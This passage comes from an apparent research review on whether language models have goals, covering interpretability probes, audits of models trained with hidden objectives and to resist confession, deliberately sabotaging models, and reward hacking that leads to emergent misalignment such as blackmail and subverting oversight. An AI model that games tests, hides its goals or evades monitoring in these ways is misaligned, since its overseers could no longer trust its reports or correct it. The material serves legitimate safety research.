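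The model made more mistakes in larger and more maze-like grids. To find out whether it had lost track of the goal or of the layout, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from its activations. The probes got about 70 per cent of the squares right. They located the model's position and the goal approximately, but were poor at finding walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were among the best moves on the reconstructed one.

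Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. The figure needs a baseline, though, since some wrong moves would also look correct on a map with random errors. It's also unclear whether the model used the map that the probes recovered. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer at the positions the probes had read, the model's moves didn't change. They could change its moves only by altering all the layers at once at certain other positions in the text.

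The clearest evidence about the model's goal came from changing the maze. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always collected the key it needed and reached the goal square. This fits a model whose only goal is to reach that square, but also one with the goal of collecting keys. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal square and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

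The model took the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. A model that cared only about the goal square would have ignored the key, and one that wanted keys for their own sake would have taken it more often. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has read so much about games. The three mazes support the claim that keys attract the model somewhat, even when they are useless, which is a less impressive finding than a hidden goal of collecting keys.

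### Attitudes read from the inside

Some philosophers think that researchers can go further and find beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model. David Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability, because it explains a model in terms of its attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it to open. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations that can play the roles of such attitudes. In their view, we have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but we have "perfect internal access" to models.

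Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this access is less useful than it seems. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. A probe that separates sentences a model treats as true from those it treats as false could be detecting either belief or acceptance. They conclude that researchers must first observe the model's behaviour while varying both the evidence and the stakes.

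This distinction applies to Mythos 5, which kept writing that its targets were simulated. It may have believed this, or it may have accepted it because doing so let the task continue. Friedman and Duede object to how researchers have used probes so far, not to probes as such. Researchers could raise the practical stakes while holding the evidence fixed, and record both the probe readings and the model's behavior. If the readings for "this is simulated" changed with the stakes alone, that would suggest acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this is a research task of its own.

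Desire is harder to establish than belief. On an account by Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a desire must have content, have effects, and dispose the system to act in ways that would bring about that content if its beliefs were true. Steering can show that an inner state has effects. Steering with Anthropic's "desperate" vector, for instance, increases both blackmail and cheating, but nobody has identified an outcome that the vector is a desire *for*. To show that a model desires to avoid replacement, researchers would have to change its beliefs about how to do so and see whether its actions changed to match, as Dennett's Tom changes buses when he learns that the shop has moved.

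The same internal finding can also support opposite conclusions about whether a model has intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined experiments which found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, represents a possible rhyme word before it writes the line leading up to it. He argued that such representations share several features with intentions, such as being about something in the future. But a second candidate rhyme also influenced the line, and he took this as a sign that the model hadn't committed to the first. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have committed to a plan often keep a second one available and let it shape how they carry out the first. More detail about the rhyme words wouldn't settle this disagreement, but it would help to see what Claude does when something blocks its first choice halfway through the line.

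Friedman and Duede are right that an inner state needs a behavioural test before anyone calls it a desire. They are less convincing when they suggest that researchers can answer most practical questions by studying behaviour across contexts and setting mental states aside. They accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't test every context in advance. Bellot and colleagues' medical example suggests why internal evidence would be useful, since an observer who could read the AI's causal model would know which treatment it would choose.

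### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are sceptical about both approaches in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because we can measure only how well a certain formal model fits a system.

Much of their case depends on how finely we describe a goal. A mouse running through a maze towards some cheese may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or keep it for later, or only to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to the description, so no list of rival descriptions is ever complete. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might have learned to look for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, and then a complete record of its brain would contain nothing about cheese.

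Behavioural measures cannot detect a goal when the environment gives it no chance to affect behaviour. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. Internal measures face the opposite problem, because systems can pursue the same goal by very different means. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrated this by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, but these did no better than guessing.

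This experiment is weak evidence against probes of language models, because those probes read a model's activations while it runs, not its raw weights. A researcher could probably have told the small networks apart by running each on a few examples from both tasks. The argument about descriptions is more serious, but it doesn't show that every claim about goals is subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, which an experiment could test. If the mouse did, that wouldn't reveal its one true goal, but it would be an objective reason to prefer "any cheese" to "this piece of cheese".

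Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. A claim that compares specific candidate goals under stated conditions meets most of their objections, unlike a claim to have found *the* goal of a model.

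### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A complete account of a network's workings might rule out all but one goal. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an account is unique, using networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation.

One network had two inputs and two inner layers of three units each. It computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. A system can do this with simpler operations in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

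The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour without the rest, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then asked which logical operation each unit in a circuit might be performing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. To test a placement, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

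Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers increased the inner layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not hold at a larger scale, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

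Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions early work that described one type of network as a machine stepping through a series of states. Williams and colleagues would welcome this variety, since they don't expect there to be one true way of dividing up a network. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their results, which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

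That reply works for many engineering purposes, but it doesn't justify naming a goal. Suppose investigators find a circuit that is active whenever a shutdown would interrupt a model's work. The circuit could be detecting threats to the model or threats to the task. If every shutdown in their data came in the middle of a task, both interpretations fit perfectly, and steering the circuit wouldn't separate them. The investigators would need to look at the circuit when the shutdown came after the task was finished. Internal evidence can help decide between two goals when it reveals something that behaviour doesn't, such as a mistaken belief about a maze, but not if the investigators have never used inputs that distinguish the goals.

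### Wording the claim

Smith and colleagues use an everyday example to show how specific a claim about a mental state can be. Someone arrives at the office without their keycard and says they left it at home. There may be no answer to whether they believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, and "they believe it's at home" is as precise as the evidence allows. Claims about a model's goals should likewise be no more specific than the evidence supports.

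| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A model edits a shutdown script in one scenario | The model sometimes edits the script in this scenario | The model wants to survive |
| Gemini resists shutdown during a task but not after it, and stops resisting when told which instruction comes first | Gemini tends to protect an unfinished task when its instructions leave the priority unclear | Gemini has a survival drive |
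| GPT-OSS-20B often moves towards a key that opens nothing | Keys attract the model somewhat, even when they are useless | The model has a hidden goal of collecting keys |
| Adding a direction built from stories about desperate characters increases blackmail | This direction can increase blackmail in these scenarios | The model blackmails people because it feels desperate |

The wording in the middle column names the conditions the researchers tested and names an inner state by how they found it. Investigators can justify the word "goal" if the model keeps working towards the same outcome by different means when its circumstances change, and if they have tested the most plausible rival outcomes. "Drive" also requires evidence from many situations. If two descriptions of a goal imply the same behaviour everywhere and no measurement could distinguish them, investigators should use the one with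 fewer assumptions.

Researchers should also state any belief that a claim about a model's goal depends on. "If Mythos 5 took its targets to be real, it put the task ahead of avoiding harm" is clumsier than "Mythos 5 is willing to harm people to finish a task". But if it later turned out that the model had sincerely believed its targets were simulated, they would have to withdraw only the second sentence.

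## Checking whether the hidden goal adds predictions

Suppose a developer has trained a model to do 47 odd things, and an investigator says that it does them all to pursue one hidden goal. If the goal predicts only those 47 things, the developer can use the list alone without losing any predictions. This is Skinner's objection that inner causes are dispensable, applied to a trained model. Miller answered the objection for thirst by showing that an inner variable can predict results that separate laws give no reason to expect. By the same standard, a hidden goal should predict a further behaviour that nobody trained.

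Researchers also want to know whether reading a model's activations helps them find a hidden goal, but this is separate from whether the goal helps predict behaviour. A goal that investigators discovered just by chatting with the model could still predict its behaviour very well. Reading activations could also reveal a planted habit that nobody has reason to call a goal.

### Five behaviours nobody trained

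In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly the case of the 47 odd things. During reinforcement learning, the scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements. Reward models make mistakes, and a model with information about these mistakes could exploit them.

The team invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor. A language model wrote documents describing the biases, including company memos, paper abstracts and a food blogger's post about chocolate in fusion cooking. Some cited an Oxford study that doesn't exist. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on these documents. This taught Haiku about the biases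 but didn't make it exploit them more than before.

Next, the team trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. They removed every example in which the other five could have applied, and left those five out of the reinforcement learning scores. The model started to exploit the five anyway, including a supposed liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

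The team also tested biases that did not appear in the model's training. They gave the model several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, such as one toward formatting text as computer code. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained needless code formatting. The model might have been copying any preference it read about, so they compared the results with those for articles about the preferences of mathematicians, academic reviewers and others. The difference was near zero before the model was trained to exploit the 47 biases, and rose during that training.

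When the team left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model exploited the untrained biases much less. Its behaviour therefore depended both on what it had read about reward models and on its training to please them. Neither a list of 47 habits nor a list of the facts it had learned would have predicted this.

Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. Under this definition, the model doesn't have to represent the objective internally, so the five untrained biases are direct evidence for the objective but not for any particular inner state.

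Skinner could have replied with a law that links training directly to behaviour. If a model reads about the behaviours reward models rate highly, and training rewards it for most of them, it will show the rest too. This law fits the five biases, but it is hard to see why anyone would have expected it without first suspecting the goal. Hempel's phosphorus raised the same difficulty. To cover the news articles as well, the law would have to include whatever the model currently believes reward models rate highly, which would make it hard to distinguish from the goal.

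*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model with public weights. After training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, this model also exploited biases that the researchers had held out of training. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not extend its behaviour to the held-out biases in the same way. A list of trained habits may therefore describe one model fairly well but miss something important about another, even though both learned from similar answers. Skinner could have attributed the difference to the training method, but he would have needed the held-out biases to discover that the method mattered.

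Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the original experiment, argues that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that they earn high scores. But the documents provide another link. One reports that AI coding tools keep suggesting the wrong style of variable name. The model may have learned to behave like the AI systems it had read about, regardless of the scores. The comparison with mathematicians doesn't rule this out, because a model that imitates AI systems has no reason to imitate mathematicians. A better test would use an article reporting that AI assistants often use a certain format even though reward models score it lower. A model whose goal was high scores should avoid the format, while one that imitated other AI systems should use it.

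### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked the same question about beliefs, namely whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do next. They used three kinds of case: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They used 500 cases of each kind, with 16 questions about each case: three about how likely something was, and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

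For each case, Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They treated it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to:

odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

The threshold is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β measures how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose the threshold for ordering a kidney test is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and β is 2. If the model's belief is 50 per cent, its odds are 1 to 1, which is four times the threshold odds. Squaring four gives odds of 16 to 1 that the model orders the test, or about 94 per cent. At a belief of 10 per cent, it orders the test about 16 per cent of the time.

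Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate on a subject and a style of question that they had not used to fit the formula. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable improvement.

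A shared belief reduces the number of laws needed, as thirst did in Miller's argument. Predicting each of 16 answers from each of the others would take 240 separate laws, while a shared belief needs only 16, one for each answer. As with thirst, this simplification could have failed. If the model had judged a patient's risk one way when stating a probability and another way when betting, no single value of z would have fitted both answers.

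A sceptic could object that the answers agree only because they all respond to the same patient's records, in which case the records would predict the decisions without any belief. Another of their experiments helps to answer this. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about the same case several times and answered questions after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. Answers given after the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning about the same case. The records were identical throughout, so they can't explain the difference. But an observer could still read the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the belief depends on anything hidden.

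For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. An observer could therefore often use the stated probability in place of the belief, much as Skinner could have used bar pressing in place of thirst. This works less well for weaker models, whose stated probabilities predict their decisions less accurately.

Smolin and Wilder did not test goals. Many of their prompts specified the model's aim by stating the terms of a bet or how bad each kind of error would be, and none of the models had a reason to hide anything. But researchers could apply the same approach to a supposed goal by inferring its strength from some of a model's decisions and using that to try to predict decisions of a different kind. If the predictions required two or three numbers instead of one, the model might have several separate tendencies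 rather than a single goal.

The study also shows that researchers can support a claim about a model's mental state without looking inside it. Searches for beliefs inside models have had mixed results. Friedman and Duede describe an early classifier that used a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones but failed on sentences containing "not". Later researchers found representations of truth that carried over better to new sentences, but it is still unclear how much these representations affect what a model does.

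### Four teams and a model with a secret

Marks and colleagues also used their model to test whether investigators could discover its goal. At first the model sometimes admitted that it was trying to please reward models, which would have made the search too easy. The documents therefore described a further bias against such admissions, and the team trained the model to resist attempts to make it confess.

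Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. They had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to biases in reward models and name more than 90 per cent of those biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the goal | Researcher-hours |
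|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | Chat and features, then a feature for the biases | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Supplied opening words, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. A researcher in New York found the crucial documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up, so the organisers split the team and let the others carry on.

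Each successful team found the invented documents in the training data. These made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million sequences the teams received, but a team that found one could search for more, or ask the model about the Oxford study and get a list of all 52 biases.

Team 3 found the hidden goal by writing the beginning of the model's answer as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention. Some of the completions mentioned reward models. A similar technique had produced a confession to making paperclips from another Claude model, so a completion of this kind isn't good evidence by itself, but the team could check it against the data.

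Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But it had never seen the training data, so it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly. The argument for a hidden goal was that the model did things its training had not rewarded, and an outsider can't make that argument without knowing what the training rewarded.

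### Whether the autoencoder revealed hidden knowledge

The researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features active at the full stop. After looking through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about biases in reward models. The organisers first thought that the autoencoder had extracted something the model knew but wouldn't disclose.

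They later tried a much simpler method, using a small, separate language model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. One of the invented documents ranked twentieth. This search did not use the model under investigation, so it could not have detected that model's hidden knowledge. The autoencoder feature might likewise have responded only because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving oddly.

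A recipe provides a better comparison. When the researchers searched the data with a recipe to which the model had added chocolate, they found other recipes. But the autoencoder showed that features for reward-model biases were active alongside features for cooking while the model was writing such a recipe. The bias features were also active when the model answered a question about wedding rings and needlessly included the atomic number of gold. Neither text mentions AI, so similar subject matter can't easily explain why these features were active.

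The features' effect is less clear. Anthropic reports that switching them on and off showed they caused the chocolate to appear. The full paper is more cautious. Strengthening a bias feature often had a large effect, but for some biases it made the biased answer less likely, and the researchers did not yet understand why. This is good evidence that the features are connected to the behaviour, but it doesn't support a simple account in which the model adds more chocolate the more it thinks about reward models.

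In the Llama replication, an autoencoder that had never been trained on the invented documents also had a relevant feature. It was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when the model read descriptions of the biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, which could explain the decimal places but hardly the films or the voting. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit, so they couldn't say whether the feature would have helped anyone who didn't already know the answer.

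### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One model and four teams are too few to show which tools work best. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, and trained them not to confess using either a milder or a tougher method. They report that the tougher method reduced confessions to about 2 per cent or less.

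Most of the behaviours planted in AuditBench's models were habits, such as flattering users, becoming increasingly enthusiastic, or inventing citations about AI safety. A few were closer to goals, such as making users emotionally attached. AuditBench therefore mostly tests whether a tool helps investigators find something hidden. A tool's success doesn't show that calling the behaviour a goal would help anyone predict more of it.

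The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each configuration, and at the end of each run it made up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
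| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Each of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. None of the three best tools looked inside the model.

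The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are networks that describe activations in words. They helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference to the success rate for models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training. For both kinds of model with the tougher training, they reduced the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

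These averages hide some large effects. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 with autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper, so it didn't need to look inside the model.

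Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped. The autoencoder and the oracles read the model's activations on 50 general prompts, which may have given it no reason to favour anyone. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated different users and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. The message-writing tool succeeded by revealing the condition that controlled the behaviour, as Skinner would have wanted.

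### When a good tool doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested some tools without the investigator. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and asked a separate model, which knew the planted behaviour, whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

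The investigator often underused a tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. The helper corrected this by running many prompts at once.

Second, the investigator could see good evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming and the format of inputs and outputs, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It is much easier to recognise evidence for a behaviour someone has already named than to think of that behaviour unaided.

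Third, tools also produced false leads. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Petri's summaries came largely from scenarios about sabotage, and they led investigators to consider ideas such as self-preservation, which was not one of the 14 planted behaviours. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those who could only chat, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. On the easiest models, their success rate was five points lower than with chat alone.

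Skinner charged that appeals to inner causes obstruct inquiry, and this result is some of the little direct evidence for that. Once the investigator had identified a possible inner cause, it spent less effort finding out what the other model did and when. But the investigator was a small language model working to a fixed limit, and people with more time might recover from a bad first idea.

The poor result for honesty steering in the first study was partly due to the particular tool used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests of an improved honesty-steering tool on AuditBench models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents. With the improved tool, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 35 to 39 per cent with the original steering tool and 42 to 44 per cent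 without steering. That is about as good as the 83 to 87 per cent achieved with AuditBench's best prompting tool on the same kinds of model. The result doesn't show how well the improved tool would work on models that had learned from conversations, which were harder for nearly every method.

### Knowing that there is something to find

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew it was looking for one. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the researchers also told investigators to look for a biased preference, but not what the preference was for, such as owls or Fanta. An investigator examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

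Success on models with planted goals therefore does not show how often a method raises false alarms. Suppose a method finds 60 per cent of hidden goals but also reports a hidden goal in 10 per cent of models that have none. If 50 models in 1,000 have a hidden goal, the method finds 30 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its reports are correct. An investigator that must finish with a list of guesses, as in AuditBench, would produce a list for a harmless model too.

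Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two models without that training for comparison. An automated program produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly without using internal tools. The program alone would have caught only one saboteur, because its overall scores and summaries left out evidence from individual conversations. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage; one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".

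Even here, the goal predicted some but not all of what the models did. Two of the saboteurs gave worse answers to questions about Anthropic's work even though they had not been trained on question-and-answer tasks, as we would expect if they had a general aim of harming the company. But the saboteurs also sometimes sabotaged coding for people outside Anthropic, particularly when it had the same format as their training examples. We would expect that from a habit tied to the format, but not from a goal of harming Anthropic. The models seem to have learned some of both the goal and the habit, although their trainers had only the goal in mind.

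Trainers may also fail to plant the behaviour they intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more often than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts that should trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that its rate was at least 20 percentage points above the original model's. Seven passed. It would be unfair to blame an investigator's tools for failing to find the behaviour in one of the other six.

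A planted goal can be harder or easier to find than one that arises unplanned. Marks and colleagues made theirs harder to find by training the model to resist interrogation about it, which developers don't normally do. But narrow training of the kind used in AuditBench can leave a small, readable trace in a network, while an unplanned goal may come from many parts of the training at once. The training data also wouldn't normally include documents that state the goal. Teams 1 to 3 used such documents as a shortcut to solve their audit. Without them, the teams would have had to work out from the rest of the data which behaviours training had rewarded.

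## Explaining where the goal came from

If the investigators had found the planted reward-model goal without reading the documents that described it, Skinner would still have asked how it got there. His objection that inner causes defer explanation applies even to a goal that has passed every other test. Saying that a model blackmails people because it wants to avoid replacement doesn't explain why it wants that. A developer who doesn't know where the goal came from can retrain this model, but may produce the same goal in the next one.

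### Rerunning the training

Skinner kept some of his pigeons for four years after training them, but he couldn't return a bird to its untrained state and train it differently. AI developers can do this with a model, and they can keep the training data, the scores and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). A researcher can then search the data for a suspected cause, find out between which checkpoints a behaviour appeared, and retrain the model with one thing changed.

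The cause may lie in an earlier stage of training than the behaviour suggests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In their tasks, a model could pass the tests without getting the mathematics right. They trained models first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. When as few as 1 per cent of the examples contained hacks, the models learned to hack, and the hacking resurfaced and increased during reinforcement learning, so someone who examined only that stage would have missed where it began.

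A model may also learn a behaviour that its training never directly rewarded. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although the training never rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised the gaming of code from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. Training the first model again without the coding tasks would have revealed the connection, which a search for rewarded sycophancy would have missed.

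### The pigeon that stopped matching

Even a complete training record may not show what the learner learned. Skinner's 1950 essay gives an example. A pigeon faced three keys in a row. The middle key, called the sample, was red or green, and one side key was red and the other green. The pigeon earned food by pecking the side key that matched the sample. When all three keys lit up at once, birds pecked the side keys regardless of colour and were right half the time, which was enough to keep them pecking. Skinner therefore lit the sample first and the side keys only after the bird had pecked it. All ten pigeons he tested this way learned to match.

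He then made food scarcer, so that correct choices produced it at most about once a minute. Birds that already matched could keep making thousands of matching choices an hour. But the apparatus now made any persistent choice correct sooner or later, so a bird could get almost as much food by always pecking the same side key or always choosing the same colour.

One bird that had learned to match developed a colour preference. When the sample was red, it pecked the sample and then the red side key, but when the sample was green, it did nothing, so the side keys stayed dark. It still collected all the food. Since it chose only when the sample was red, its choices were matches, and Skinner's apparatus recorded them on its graph of correct responses. The bird's pauses during green samples would have appeared as steps in the line, but the printed graph is too small to show them.

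Skinner next reversed the task, giving food only when the bird chose the opposite colour, and the bird gradually learned to do so. When he restored the original task, the bird pecked the sample, whatever its colour, and then chose the matching side key.

The same bird had therefore behaved differently before and after the reversal, although the rule for earning food was the same. Other birds kept matching throughout the food shortage. The rule explains why a colour preference could survive, but not why this bird developed one. Skinner could tell what the bird had learned only by seeing how it responded to a green sample.

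Game-playing programs later provided similar cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent, described in 2022, that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, both habits earn the same reward, so someone has to move the coin to find out which one the agent has. The paper also mentions a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. The developers knew exactly what they had rewarded in both cases.

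### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking on the company's own coding tasks then misbehaved elsewhere. This spread of a narrow bad habit is called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about undesirable goals and tried to subvert oversight.

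The researchers also trained models with an added instruction that hacking was acceptable. These models still learned to hack, but they misbehaved much less in tests that did not include the instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a reduction of 75 to 90 per cent and say that Anthropic has started to use the technique, called inoculation prompting, when training Claude. Ordinary safety training after the hacking was less effective. It removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70 per cent remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

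Jose and Stastny repeated the main experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass, for example by making its program exit before any test ran. They trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed. The researchers then looked for unrelated misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to block a new monitoring system, or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

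The researchers ran each version of the training five times. Models that learned to hack without permission became clearly more misaligned. Models whose instructions included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also learned to hack, but scored about the same on misconduct as models that never learned to hack. The tasks and scoring were identical, so the instruction must account for the difference. Searching the training data could have suggested this explanation, but testing it required rerunning the training.

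The result doesn't hold everywhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open models because they did not have Claude's weights or the details of its training. They chose the Olmo 3 series partly because its developers have published the data and checkpoints from every stage. Most of the models learned to hack when the prompt described how, but the resulting misconduct was inconsistent, and giving them permission to hack had no clear benefit. On two tests, the worst results came from models trained with inoculation prompts. However, the researchers trained only one model with each instruction and used a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Later runs suggested that this penalty reduces emergent misalignment.

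Their results show how much can depend on chance. In one experiment they trained two copies of Olmo 7B on the same documents, tasks and rewards, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, which answers a model tries. One copy framed its colleague in 65 per cent of tests and the other in 39 per cent. For the larger Olmo 32B, the figures were 25 and 15 per cent. Someone who knew everything the developers had chosen about the training could not have predicted these differences.

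### What the instruction changes

A behaviourist would say the instruction is part of the contingency. The model learned to cheat in a situation that included permission to cheat, and later tests put it in a different situation. Skinner's pigeons, trained to peck a yellow triangle, likewise pecked much less when the triangle was red. On this account, the misconduct should return when the prompt again resembles the training prompt.

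On a rival account, the instruction changes what the model learns about itself. Golechha and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment happens when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". A model with permission to hack isn't doing anything bad, so it shouldn't generalise in this way. If this account is right, restoring the permission should bring back the hacking without producing blackmail or malice.

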